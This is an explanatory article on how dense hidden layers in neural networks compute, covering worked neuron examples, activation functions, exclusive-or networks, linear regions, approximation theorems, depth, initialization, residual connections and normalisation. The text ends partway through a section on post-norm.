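# Dense hidden layers in neural networks: how the activations of one layer drive the next

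## What are a dense layer, its weights and its activations?

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable constants, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that list on. In a dense, or fully connected, layer, every input number can affect every output number. The layer's constants are its weights and biases, which are set by training. Its output numbers are its activations, which exist only while the network runs on a particular input. Much of the research into how trained networks work concerns what people can learn from the weights, the activations, or both together.

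The first list of numbers is the input, such as the pixels of an image, and the last is the output. Any layer in between is a hidden layer. The data specify the inputs and the desired outputs, but not what a hidden layer should compute.

### One neuron

A dense layer consists of neurons, which older texts call units. A neuron holds one weight for each of its inputs, plus one further constant, the bias. It multiplies each input by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation:

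z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The neuron then applies an activation function f to this sum, and the result, a = f(z), is its activation. The function must be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can.

*Neural Networks*, a chapter in an earlier version of the textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), *Speech and Language Processing (3rd ed. draft)*, works through a neuron with weights [0.2, 0.3, 0.9] and a bias of 0.5. For the input [0.5, 0.6, 0.1], multiplying each input by its weight gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09. These add up to 0.37, and adding the bias gives a pre-activation of 0.87. The chapter's activation function is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applying it to 0.87 gives an activation of 0.70.

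The sum of products, 0.37, is the dot product of the weights and the input, and it roughly measures how well the two match. Reversing the order of the inputs, to [0.1, 0.6, 0.5], raises the dot product to 0.65 because the larger inputs now multiply the larger weights. The dot product equals the length of the weight vector times the length of the input vector times the cosine of the angle between them. The reversal narrowed that angle from about 61 degrees to about 32. The dot product is zero when the input is at right angles to the weights and negative when it points the opposite way. It also depends on the input's length, so doubling every input doubles the dot product without changing the input's direction.

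The bias sets how well the input must match the weights before the neuron responds. With a bias of −0.5, the pre-activation is positive only when the dot product exceeds 0.5. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes the bias as a threshold with its sign reversed.

### Activation functions

Modern networks mostly use activation functions other than the sigmoid in their hidden layers. The table gives the values of the three that matter most for dense layers, at the pre-activation from the example and at its negative.

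| Function | Formula | At z = 0.87 | At z = −0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0.87 | 0 |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | 0.70 | −0.17 |
| SiLU (Swish) | z · σ(z) | 0.61 | −0.26 |

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive z unchanged and turns a negative z into zero, so it multiplies z by one or zero depending on its sign. GELU instead multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls at or below z. This multiplier rises smoothly from near zero for very negative z to near one for large positive z. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU as the average output of a random switch that keeps z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise outputs zero.

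SiLU has the same form, but multiplies z by sigmoid(z). It is close to ReLU for large positive or negative z, but dips below zero in between. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) gives its lowest value as about −0.28, near z = −1.28.

The choice among these activation functions seems to make a modest difference to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured error rates of 7.89% for GELU and 8.16% for ReLU. They reported that SiLU did worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU. Elfwing and colleagues trained networks to play a variant of Tetris and found that SiLU did clearly better than ReLU in networks with one hidden layer, but not significantly differently in deeper ones.

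The choice of activation function affects how to interpret a neuron's activation. A ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation outputs exactly zero, so it adds nothing to the next layer. A GELU or SiLU neuron with a negative pre-activation usually outputs a small negative number, which the next layer still multiplies by its weights, so whether the neuron counts as "off" is a matter of degree.

### From one neuron to a layer

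All the neurons of a dense layer read the same input, each with its own weights and bias. Stacking the weights into a table, one row per neuron, lets a single formula cover the whole layer:

a = f(Wx + b)

For a layer with n inputs and m neurons, the objects have these shapes:

- x, the input, is a list of n numbers.
- W, the weight matrix, has m rows and n columns. The entry in row j and column i is the weight on the connection from input i to neuron j.
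- b, the biases, is a list of m numbers, one per neuron.
- Wx + b is the list of m pre-activations.
- a is the list of m activations, which f produces by acting on each pre-activation separately.

Each row of W therefore holds the weights one neuron applies to its inputs, and each column holds the weights all the neurons apply to one input. Papers on transformers often use xW instead of Wx, which only swaps the roles of rows and columns.

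*Dense Layers*, a page of online notes on neural networks, uses "dense layer" to mean only the matrix multiplication and the optional bias, and many programming libraries also treat the activation function f as a separate step. A broader definition includes f in the layer, so the layer's outputs are the activations.

The main difference between weights and activations is that, after training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the network computes new activations each time. In the example, the neuron's weights stayed at [0.2, 0.3, 0.9] when the input was reversed, but its pre-activation went from 0.87 to 1.15. A trained model's file contains weights and biases but no activations, so you have to run the network on an input to get them.

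Weights and activations also differ in number. A dense layer with 1,000 input values and 1,000 neurons has a million weights and 1,000 biases, but it produces only 1,000 activations for each example. Over 10,000 examples, it produces ten million activations using the same weights.

A convolutional layer uses far fewer weights than a dense layer. Each of its neurons reads only a small patch of the input, and neurons at different places share one set of weights, called a filter. The deep Tetris networks of Elfwing and colleagues had both kinds of layer. The first layer applied 15 filters of 5 × 5 cells to a board of 10 × 20 cells, which takes 375 weights. A dense layer of 250 neurons, the size of the one they used later in the network, would have needed 50,000 weights to read the board directly. The convolutional design assumes that neighbouring cells belong together and that a pattern means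 much the same wherever it occurs. The dense design makes no such assumption. If someone shuffled the inputs into a different fixed order, a dense layer could learn the same function with the columns of its weight matrix shuffled to match.

### Dense layers in a transformer

Most dense layers of interest today are in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the design, this vector had 512 numbers. The vectors then go through a series of layers, each with two main parts, attention and an MLP block. Attention moves information between tokens by computing, at each position, a weighted sum of vectors from other positions. In models that generate text, it doesn't use later positions. The MLP block works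 on each token's vector separately. A final step converts the last layer's vectors into probabilities for the next token.

The word "weight" has a second meaning in the term "attention weights." *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) defines these using vectors that the network has just computed, so they change with every text and belong with the activations under the distinction above.

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a historical name for a network of dense layers. The original block computes

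FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The first half is a dense layer with ReLU, which expands the 512 numbers to 2,048 hidden activations. The second half is a linear map back down to 512. The two matrices hold about 2.1 million weights. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives this fourfold expansion as typical, though many newer models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two values computed from the input. Every block adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream.

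*Attention Is All You Need* applies the block to each position "separately and identically", with different weights in each layer of the network. Because the block processes each position separately, one token can influence another only through attention. Because the weights are the same at every position, identical vectors at different positions give identical outputs, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) demonstrates with a short program. Each token has 2,048 hidden activations in one block, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces about two million.

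### How the weights come about

Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from small random values and improves them step by step, and the standard way to compute each improvement is backpropagation. In the version that Rumelhart and colleagues published, a forward pass runs the network on an example, layer by layer, and compares the output with the desired one. The error E is half the sum of the squared differences. A backward pass then works from the output towards the input and uses the chain rule of calculus to find how E would change with each weight. For the weight from neuron i to neuron j the answer is a simple product:

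∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = ∂E/∂zⱼ · aᵢ

The first factor measures how sensitive the error is to the receiving neuron's pre-activation, and the second is the sending neuron's activation. Training then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. Activations therefore help determine the weights. If a sending neuron outputs zero on an example, that example doesn't change the weights on its outgoing connections. Language models use a different measure of error, based on the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, but the backward pass works the same way.

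*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described a machine whose units fire when their summed input reaches a threshold. Rosenblatt thought that memory lies in the connections and not in stored images of past stimuli, which is close to how people now think about weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single unit of this kind cannot compute some very simple functions, the best known being "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One unit can only divide its inputs with a straight line, and no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). An intermediate layer with suitable weights solves the problem. Perceptrons had feature detectors between input and output, but Rumelhart and colleagues did not count these as true hidden units, because people had set their incoming connections by hand and the detectors did not learn.

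In their 1986 paper, they also trained the hidden units and examined what those units had learned. One small network used two hidden neurons to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle. The weights into one of these neurons are 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2, so equal inputs in mirror positions cancel. A symmetrical pattern gives a sum of zero, the negative bias keeps both hidden neurons off, and the output neuron, which has a positive bias, comes on. The weights' sizes are in a ratio of about 1 : 2 : 4, which ensures that no other pattern cancels.

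A second network learned two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the relative. After training on 100 of the 104 possible facts, it got the remaining four right. Twenty-four inputs, one per person, were connected to six hidden neurons, and the paper shows the 144 weights on these connections as black and white rectangles whose area gives their size. One neuron had come to separate the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family, though none of this was explicit in the input. The paper also shows the activations across the whole network as it answers the question about Colin's aunts.

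The authors made the weights easier to read by shrinking every weight by 0.2% after each change, so that only useful ones stayed large. It also helped that each input stood for a named person, so a weight from Colin to a hidden neuron had an obvious meaning. In deeper layers, the inputs are the activations of other hidden neurons, which have no names.

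## How do the activations of one layer produce those of the next?

A dense layer treats the activations it receives exactly as the first layer treats the original input. For two hidden layers,

a₁ = f(W₁x + b₁)

a₂ = f(W₂a₁ + b₂)

and so on up to the output layer, which often omits f.

An activation's contribution to a neuron in the next layer is the activation multiplied by the weight connecting them. A neuron's pre-activation is the sum of the contributions it receives, plus its bias. A large activation can therefore have little effect on a neuron if the connecting weight is small, and the same activation can raise one neuron's pre-activation and lower another's if the two weights have opposite signs.

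### A network that computes exclusive-or

Two hidden neurons are enough for exclusive-or, the function that defeats a single threshold unit:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

All four weights into the hidden neurons are 1. The hidden biases are 0 and −1, and the output weights are 1 and −2. The table shows the network's calculations for each of the four inputs, where z₁ and z₂ are the two pre-activations. University lecture slides by Kang also use exclusive-or and two ReLU neurons to introduce hidden layers.

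| x₁, x₂ | z₁ | z₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Contribution of h₁ | Contribution of h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The first hidden neuron counts how many inputs are 1. The second is active only when both are, so it detects "and". The output needs both neurons to compute XOR. The count alone is correct for three of the four input pairs but gives 2 instead of 0 for (1, 1), and the "and" neuron has the same activation for (0, 0) and (0, 1), which need different outputs. Subtracting twice the second activation from the first corrects the output for (1, 1) and doesn't change the other three.

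The output is 0 for (0, 0) because both hidden neurons are inactive, and 0 for (1, 1) because both are active and their contributions cancel. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden activations, so no later layer that receives only these activations can recover which input was 1.

Other hidden neurons could produce the same function. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) shows an exclusive-or network in which one hidden neuron computes "or", the other computes "not both", and the output neuron computes "and". So the function a network computes doesn't determine what its hidden neurons detect. Even when the hidden neurons detect the same things, the weights can differ, because doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

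### Why linear layers collapse into one

A single linear layer computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and no choice of the three constants gives exclusive-or. The outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Exclusive-or requires the first sum to be 0 and the second to be 2. The formula with the smallest squared error outputs 1/2 for every input.

Applying a threshold to the output doesn't rescue it, since no straight line separates the two pairs of inputs.

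Stacking linear layers doesn't help either, because two of them multiply out into one:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix and the second bracket is a single list of biases, so the two layers reduce to one. Repeating this step reduces any number of such layers to one.

Removing ReLU makes the exclusive-or network linear, with y = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2 − x₁ − x₂. The outputs for the four inputs in the table become 2, 1, 1 and 0, so only the output for (0, 0) is wrong. That is the only one of the four inputs for which ReLU changes anything. It turns the second neuron's pre-activation of −1 into 0, whereas without ReLU that neuron contributes −2 × −1 = 2 to the output.

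### On/off patterns and linear regions

ReLU multiplies its pre-activation by one or by zero. Once the input is fixed, so are these multipliers, and the network is linear apart from the biases. To write this down, let D be a square matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A neuron with a positive pre-activation gets a 1 and every other neuron gets a 0. Then

h = D(W₁x + b₁)

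y = W₂h + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

This is the collapsed formula again, except that D has deleted the neurons that are off. The exclusive-or network has

- W₁ = [[1, 1], [1, 1]], with one inner bracket per row
- b₁ = [0, −1]
- W₂ = [1, −2]
- b₂ = 0.

For the input (1, 0), the pre-activations are 1 and 0, so D keeps only the first neuron. W₂D is [1, 0], W₂DW₁ is [1, 1] and the constant is 0, so the network here computes y = x₁ + x₂, which gives 1.

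For the input (1, 1), both neurons are on, so D removes neither. W₂DW₁ is [−1, −1] and the constant is −2 × −1 = 2. The network therefore computes y = 2 − x₁ − x₂, which is 0 at this input. The weights are the same as before, but a small increase in x₁ now lowers the output, whereas it would raise the output inside the region where only the first neuron is on.

The inputs need not be 0 or 1. Over the whole plane, the network has three on/off patterns:

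| Inputs | Neurons on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 < x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | h₁ | x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ > 1 | h₁ and h₂ | 2 − x₁ − x₂ |

These are the network's linear regions, the areas of input space in which it computes one linear function plus a constant. Two parallel lines separate them. The formulas on either side of a line agree along it, so the output never jumps, although its slope changes abruptly. The input (1, 0) lies on the second line, and both formulas give 1 there. Only three of the four possible on/off patterns occur, because the second neuron can never be on while the first is off.

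Each deeper layer adds its own on/off matrix. With two hidden layers, the matrix that acts on the input is W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, where D₂ depends on the first layer's output. Within any one on/off pattern, a linear inequality in the original inputs determines whether each neuron is on or off. The inputs that satisfy all these inequalities form a region with flat sides and no dents, which is why *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes deep ReLU networks as dividing the input space into convex polytopes.

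Two activation patterns can share one linear region. In the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), one neuron is on for positive x and the other for negative x, but y = x in both cases, so the network has two patterns and one linear region. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats neighbouring regions as one if they compute the same linear function, and *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that there are never more linear regions than regions defined by patterns.

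In one hidden layer with two inputs, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line. Ten lines can cut a plane into at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, so most of the 1,024 conceivable patterns of ten neurons never occur. Adding layers raises this limit quickly. For n hidden layers of width k and m inputs, *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* gives an upper bound on the number of patterns that grows as k to the power mn. With two inputs, this is on the order of 900 for thirty neurons in one layer and a million for thirty neurons in three layers of ten. Pascanu and colleagues derived a lower bound on the maximum number of linear regions. As *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) recounts, they concluded that deep ReLU networks can have exponentially more linear regions than shallow ones with the same number of parameters.

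These numbers all assume the best possible choice of weights. Ordinary networks have far fewer regions, which is what "surprisingly few" refers to in the title of the 2019 paper, so the maximum number of regions is a poor guide to what a trained network does.

GELU and SiLU also fit this formula, but D then holds fractions, because their multipliers are Φ(z) and σ(z). The formula for y is still exact for any given input, but D changes slightly with every change of input, and there are no regions in which the network is strictly linear. The multiplier also differs from the slope. At z = 0.87, GELU multiplies its input by about 0.81, but a small increase in z raises the output by about 1.05 times that increase. For ReLU, the multiplier and the slope are equal everywhere except at zero, where the slope is undefined.

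### Following a change forward

Suppose one hidden activation aᵢ rises slightly while the input stays the same. Every neuron j in the next layer receives the change multiplied by the weight wⱼᵢ. If neuron j is on, it passes the change along, and if it is off, the change stops there. With an output weight vⱼ for each of these neurons, the derivative of the output is

∂y/∂aᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ dⱼ wⱼᵢ

where dⱼ is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. Each term belongs to one path from aᵢ to the output, and its size is the product of the weights and on/off factors along the path.

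The rule extends to any number of layers. With two further hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, there are a million paths to a single output. Multiplying the matrices W and D in order adds up all the paths without listing them, and backpropagation computes the same sum starting from the output. If a neuron is off, every path through it contributes nothing. The products also grow or shrink as the number of layers increases, which matters a great deal for training deep networks.

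An activation's direct effect on the output can differ from its total effect when it can reach the output by more than one route. The direct effect is the change in the output through the connection between them, with all other neurons held at their old values. The total effect also includes the changes that result when the neurons in between recompute their activations. Neighbouring layers have no neurons between them, so an activation's direct and total effects on the next layer are equal.

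A small rewiring of the exclusive-or network separates them. Let the second hidden neuron read the first one in place of the inputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(h₁ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

This computes the same output as the original for every input. When x₁ + x₂ is positive, h₁ equals that sum, and when it is negative, h₂ is zero in both versions. h₁ now affects the output both directly, with weight 1, and through h₂, with the product of the weights, 1 × −2 = −2, when h₂ is on. The table gives the change in y for the input (1, 1), where h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = 0.

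| Change to h₁ | Direct effect (h₂ stays at 1) | Total effect (h₂ recomputed) |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 2.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| From 2 to 0 | −2 | 0 |

For the small change, the direct effect is positive but the total effect is negative. In the original wiring, h₁ had no route through h₂, and its total effect was +0.1. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore respond differently when someone changes the same activation by the same amount.

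In the second row, the derivative gives the wrong prediction for the effect of setting h₁ to zero. At this input, the derivative of y with respect to h₁, counting both routes, is −1, so lowering h₁ from 2 to 0 should raise the output by 2. Instead, the output rises from 0 to 1 as h₁ falls to 1, then returns to 0 because h₂ switches off and only the direct route remains. A derivative describes the current on/off pattern, and setting an activation to zero often changes that pattern.

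### What width buys

A wide enough hidden layer can approximate almost any function. For a single input x between 0 and 1, it can do this with neurons that each output 0 when x is below a threshold and 1 otherwise. The thresholds are evenly spaced, and each neuron's output weight equals the change in the target function since the previous threshold. As x increases, the neurons switch on one after another, and their weighted sum follows the target in steps. Mukherjee and Talukdar show that if the target never rises or falls faster than C per unit of x, C/ε neurons (rounded up) keep the error within ε. For example, if C is 2, 200 neurons keep the error within 0.01.

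Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved a much more general result, which holds for any continuous activation function that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. For any continuous function of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any error ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of the function at every point. The proof assumes that some continuous function can't be approximated this way and derives a contradiction, so it doesn't produce the weights.

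Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989), proved a similar theorem for any "squashing function", one that never decreases and goes from 0 to 1, whether or not it is continuous. They also showed that n hidden neurons can exactly reproduce any table of n distinct inputs and their outputs, though this does not constrain the network's outputs between the listed inputs.

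ReLU grows without limit, so it is not a squashing function, but it falls under a theorem that Leshno and colleagues published in 1993 and that Mukherjee and Talukdar include in their survey. One hidden layer with a continuous activation function can approximate every continuous function on this domain if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial. GELU and SiLU also meet this condition. Polynomials fail for much the same reason that linear layers collapse, since a sum of quadratic functions is quadratic however many there are.

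These theorems leave out most of what an engineer would want to know, such as how many neurons a network needs. Cybenko placed no limit on the number of neurons or the size of the weights. He suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", because the number needed can grow so quickly with the number of inputs. For example, a construction that divides the input space into cells 0.1 wide needs on the order of 100 neurons for two inputs and ten billion for ten.

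That suspicion seems right for arbitrary functions but too pessimistic for some useful ones. Barron showed in 1993 that for functions whose high-frequency components are limited in a particular sense, the squared error of the best network falls at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the number of hidden neurons. Quadrupling the number of neurons therefore halves the typical error, whatever the number of inputs. The constant of proportionality depends on the function, though, and can be very large.

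A proof that good weights exist does not guarantee that training will find them. Hornik and colleagues concluded that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden neurons, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between inputs and targets. Their result rules out a fundamental inability like that of single-layer perceptrons, but the first two causes could still account for many failures.

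### What depth buys

Since one hidden layer is enough in principle, the case for more layers has to rest on economy. The clearest example is a function built by repeating one small network. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used the tent-shaped function

m(x) = ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2))

which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The part inside the outer ReLU is the exclusive-or network with both inputs set to x. Its three values at 0, 1/2 and 1 are the network's outputs for the pairs (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 1).

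Feeding the output of one tent into another doubles the number of peaks. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the first tent's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second tent's output goes up and down once. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, the first tent's output falls back to 0, and the second's goes up and down again. The result has peaks at 1/4 and 3/4. A chain of k tents has 2ᵏ⁻¹ peaks and 2ᵏ straight pieces.

Each tent takes three neurons, so a chain of 20 tents uses 60 neurons and has 1,048,576 straight pieces. Along a line, a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons gains at most one bend per neuron, so it would need more than a million neurons to produce the same graph. The chain needs far fewer because it composes functions instead of adding them. If one function has p straight pieces and another has q, their sum has at most p + q pieces, while feeding one into the other can give p × q.

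Telgarsky also showed that shallow networks of limited width can't even approximate the graph closely. He took 2ᵏ evenly spaced points with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. A network with 2k layers of at most two neurons labels all of them correctly. A network with l layers, each with at most 2^((k−3)/l − 1) neurons, mislabels at least a sixth of them. For k = 43, a network with two layers of 524,288 neurons mislabels at least a sixth of the points, while 86 layers of at most two neurons are enough to label them all correctly.

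Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the result to average error over a continuous range of inputs. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons that no ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ neurons can approximate with an average error below 1/64. The deep network saves neurons only when k is large enough. At k = 10, it has 3,012 neurons, more than the shallow networks' limit of 1,024. At k = 20, it has 24,012 neurons in 16,008 layers, while a network of at most 20 layers would need more than a million neurons to match it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version of the theorem in which the deep network's depth grows only with the square of the shallow network's depth.

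According to Mukherjee and Talukdar, even with unlimited depth, ReLU networks can approximate every continuous function of d inputs only if their layers are at least d + 1 neurons wide.

The theorems also concern particular functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* limits the conclusion to "some explicit functions", and Telgarsky proved that functions with this advantage are fairly rare. If someone assigns random labels to enough points, a deep network of a given size will almost certainly get at least a quarter of them wrong, whatever its weights. His chain of k tents is also extremely steep, with a slope of 2ᵏ, so with 20 tents, moving the input by a millionth can take the output from one extreme to the other. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), by Eldan and Shamir, avoids this with a function of many inputs that gets only moderately steeper as the number of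 inputs grows. Two hidden layers of moderate width can express it, but a single hidden layer needs a width exponential in the number of inputs.

Steepness matters because training has to find the weights. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) shows that shallow networks barely outperform a constant guess on a version of Telgarsky's function with outputs of plus or minus one. It argues that gradient descent, the standard training method, therefore fails to learn the function even in networks deep enough to represent it. If that is right, training would not learn the functions that show the advantage of depth most dramatically, and the benefit of depth in practice must come from functions that shallow networks can at least partly approximate.

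## What keeps the signal from fading or exploding over many layers?

Activations going forward and derivatives going backward pass through the same weights, and each layer scales them by some factor. Even if that factor is only modestly above or below 1, the activations and derivatives become enormous or negligible after a few dozen layers, and training fails. At the start of training, when the weights are random, the factor depends only on the number of neurons in each layer and the variance of the weights.

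### The factor per layer

Take a stack of dense ReLU layers with n neurons each. Draw every weight independently from a distribution that is symmetric about zero and has variance s, and set all biases to zero. A neuron's pre-activation is then a sum of n products, z = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ. Each product has mean zero and variance s·E[a²], where E[a²] is the average squared activation. The products are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

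Var(z) = n · s · E[a²]

The activations came from the previous layer's pre-activations, which were as likely to be negative as positive. ReLU turned the negative half into zeros and left the rest alone, so E[a²] is half the previous layer's variance. Therefore

Var(z in layer l) = (n·s/2) · Var(z in layer l − 1)

The table applies this factor 32 times, starting from a variance of 1. The typical size is the square root of the variance.

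| Weight variance s | Factor per layer | Variance after 32 layers | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000015 |
| 2/n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/n | 1.5 | 4 × 10⁵ | 660 |

With 1,000 neurons per layer, the weights in the three rows have typical sizes of 0.032, 0.045 and 0.055, so the difference between a signal that vanishes and one that explodes is easy to miss by eye. Small errors do little harm, though, since variance that grows by 1% per layer rises by only 37% over 32 layers.

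This kind of calculation goes back to *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), in which Glorot and Bengio studied dense networks with S-shaped activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. Tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly a straight line around zero. On that straight part it doesn't halve the signal, so the factor is n·s. The usual recipe at the time drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. Those weights have a variance of 1/(3n), which cuts the signal's variance to a third at every layer. For layers of equal width, Glorot and Bengio recommended s = 1/n instead.

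With ReLU, their recommendation gives the first row of the table. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) added the missing factor of one half, which gave s = 2/n. They tested this rule on image classifiers made mostly of convolutional layers, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. A 22-layer network learned with either rule, though its error began to fall sooner with 2/n. A 30-layer network learned with 2/n but stalled completely with 1/n. Where both rules worked, final accuracy was almost the same (33.8% against 33.9% error in one comparison), so the choice of rule seems to matter mainly for getting training started.

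### The same condition in reverse

Backpropagation sums derivatives over a neuron's outgoing connections, and receiving neurons that are off contribute nothing. In a random network half of the neurons are off, so the variance of the derivatives is also multiplied by n·s/2 at each layer as they pass backwards.

If neighbouring layers differ in width, keeping the forward signal steady requires a different weight variance from keeping the backward signal steady, because the forward sum runs over a neuron's incoming connections and the backward sum over its outgoing ones. For their nearly linear networks, Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise variance of 2/(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the widths of the two layers the weights connect. Kaiming He and colleagues pointed out that satisfying either condition is enough, because the mismatches cancel across the layers and leave only the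 ratio between the first and last widths.

When s is too small, late layers have tiny activations and early layers have tiny derivatives. The weight gradients are products of the two, so they are about equally small in every layer. Glorot and Bengio were somewhat surprised to find that the weight gradients stayed roughly constant across layers even when the derivatives faded. Training in a badly scaled network therefore tends to stall in every layer, which matches what He and colleagues saw in their 30-layer network.

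### Whether two inputs stay apart

Activations can stay the right size and still lose information about the input. If every input produces nearly the same activations after 30 layers, the output can't depend much on the input. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), by Poole and colleagues, analyzes this problem with mean-field methods from physics, which replace the many random weights with their average effect. In very wide networks with random weights, the size of the activations and the angle between two inputs' activations follow almost deterministic rules.

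In tanh networks with small random weights, two different inputs become more alike with every layer. This is the ordered regime. With large weights, the network is in the chaotic regime, where two nearly identical inputs drift apart until their similarity is lost. The boundary between the two regimes is called the "edge of chaos". *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), by Schoenholz and colleagues, measured how many layers information survives. Information about the size of a single input always fades over a limited depth. Information about how similar two inputs are lasts longer, and at the edge of chaos it can survive to any depth. Gradients fade in the ordered regime and explode in the chaotic one, because a derivative describes what happens to a very small difference.

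For the ReLU network with s = 2/n, the rule for the angle θ between two inputs is short enough to follow by hand:

cos θ_new = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

Two inputs that start at right angles are 71° apart after one layer, 29° after ten and about 13° after 32. So a network that preserves the signal's size exactly still reduces the angle between inputs, though slowly enough that a few dozen layers don't erase the difference.

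All these results concern untrained networks. Glorot and Bengio noted that their variance calculation stops applying once training begins, because the weights are then no longer independent of the activations. In their experiments, derivatives initially tended to shrink as they passed back through the layers, but this trend reversed very early in training. Good initial weights help training get started, but keeping the signal in range afterwards requires changes to the network's structure.

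### Residual connections

A residual connection adds the output of a block F to its input, which is how a transformer builds up its residual stream:

x_new = x + F(x)

The next block then receives the previous block's input plus a change, whereas in a plain stack it would receive a completely new vector. In the backward pass, the derivative of each block is 1 plus the derivative of F, so a gradient can reach early layers even through blocks where the derivative of F is close to zero.

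The addition prevents fading but can make the signal grow. If F's output has the same variance as its input and is independent of it, each block doubles the variance, and 32 blocks multiply it by about four billion. *Deep Residual Networks and Weight Initialization* (2017) shows that random weights avoid this only if their variance also shrinks with the number of blocks L, as c/(nL) for some constant c. If each block adds 1/L of the signal's current variance, the total grows by a factor of (1 + 1/L)ᴸ, which stays below 2.72 at any depth.

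GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, used a similar rule for its initial weights. *KiteNorm* (2026) compared this with building the scaling permanently into each block, and the permanent version did worse in a 48-layer transformer.

### Normalisation

Normalisation rescales a vector just before or after a block. Most current language models use RMSNorm, which divides each of the d entries by the vector's root mean square:

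yⱼ = γⱼ · xⱼ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

The γⱼ are learned scales and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries first and adds a learned shift at the end. Both normalise each token's vector separately.

Without γ and ε, RMSNorm turns [1, 2, 3] into [0.46, 0.93, 1.39], and it turns [10, 20, 30] into the same vector. The next block therefore receives the vector's direction but almost no information about its length. The output for each entry also depends on all the others, through the denominator. Because RMSNorm ignores scale, its derivatives shrink as the input grows, so a change of fixed size affects the output less, as *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains for LayerNorm.

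It matters where the normalisation goes. The original transformer normalised after each addition, an arrangement called post-norm:

x_new = Norm(x + F(x))

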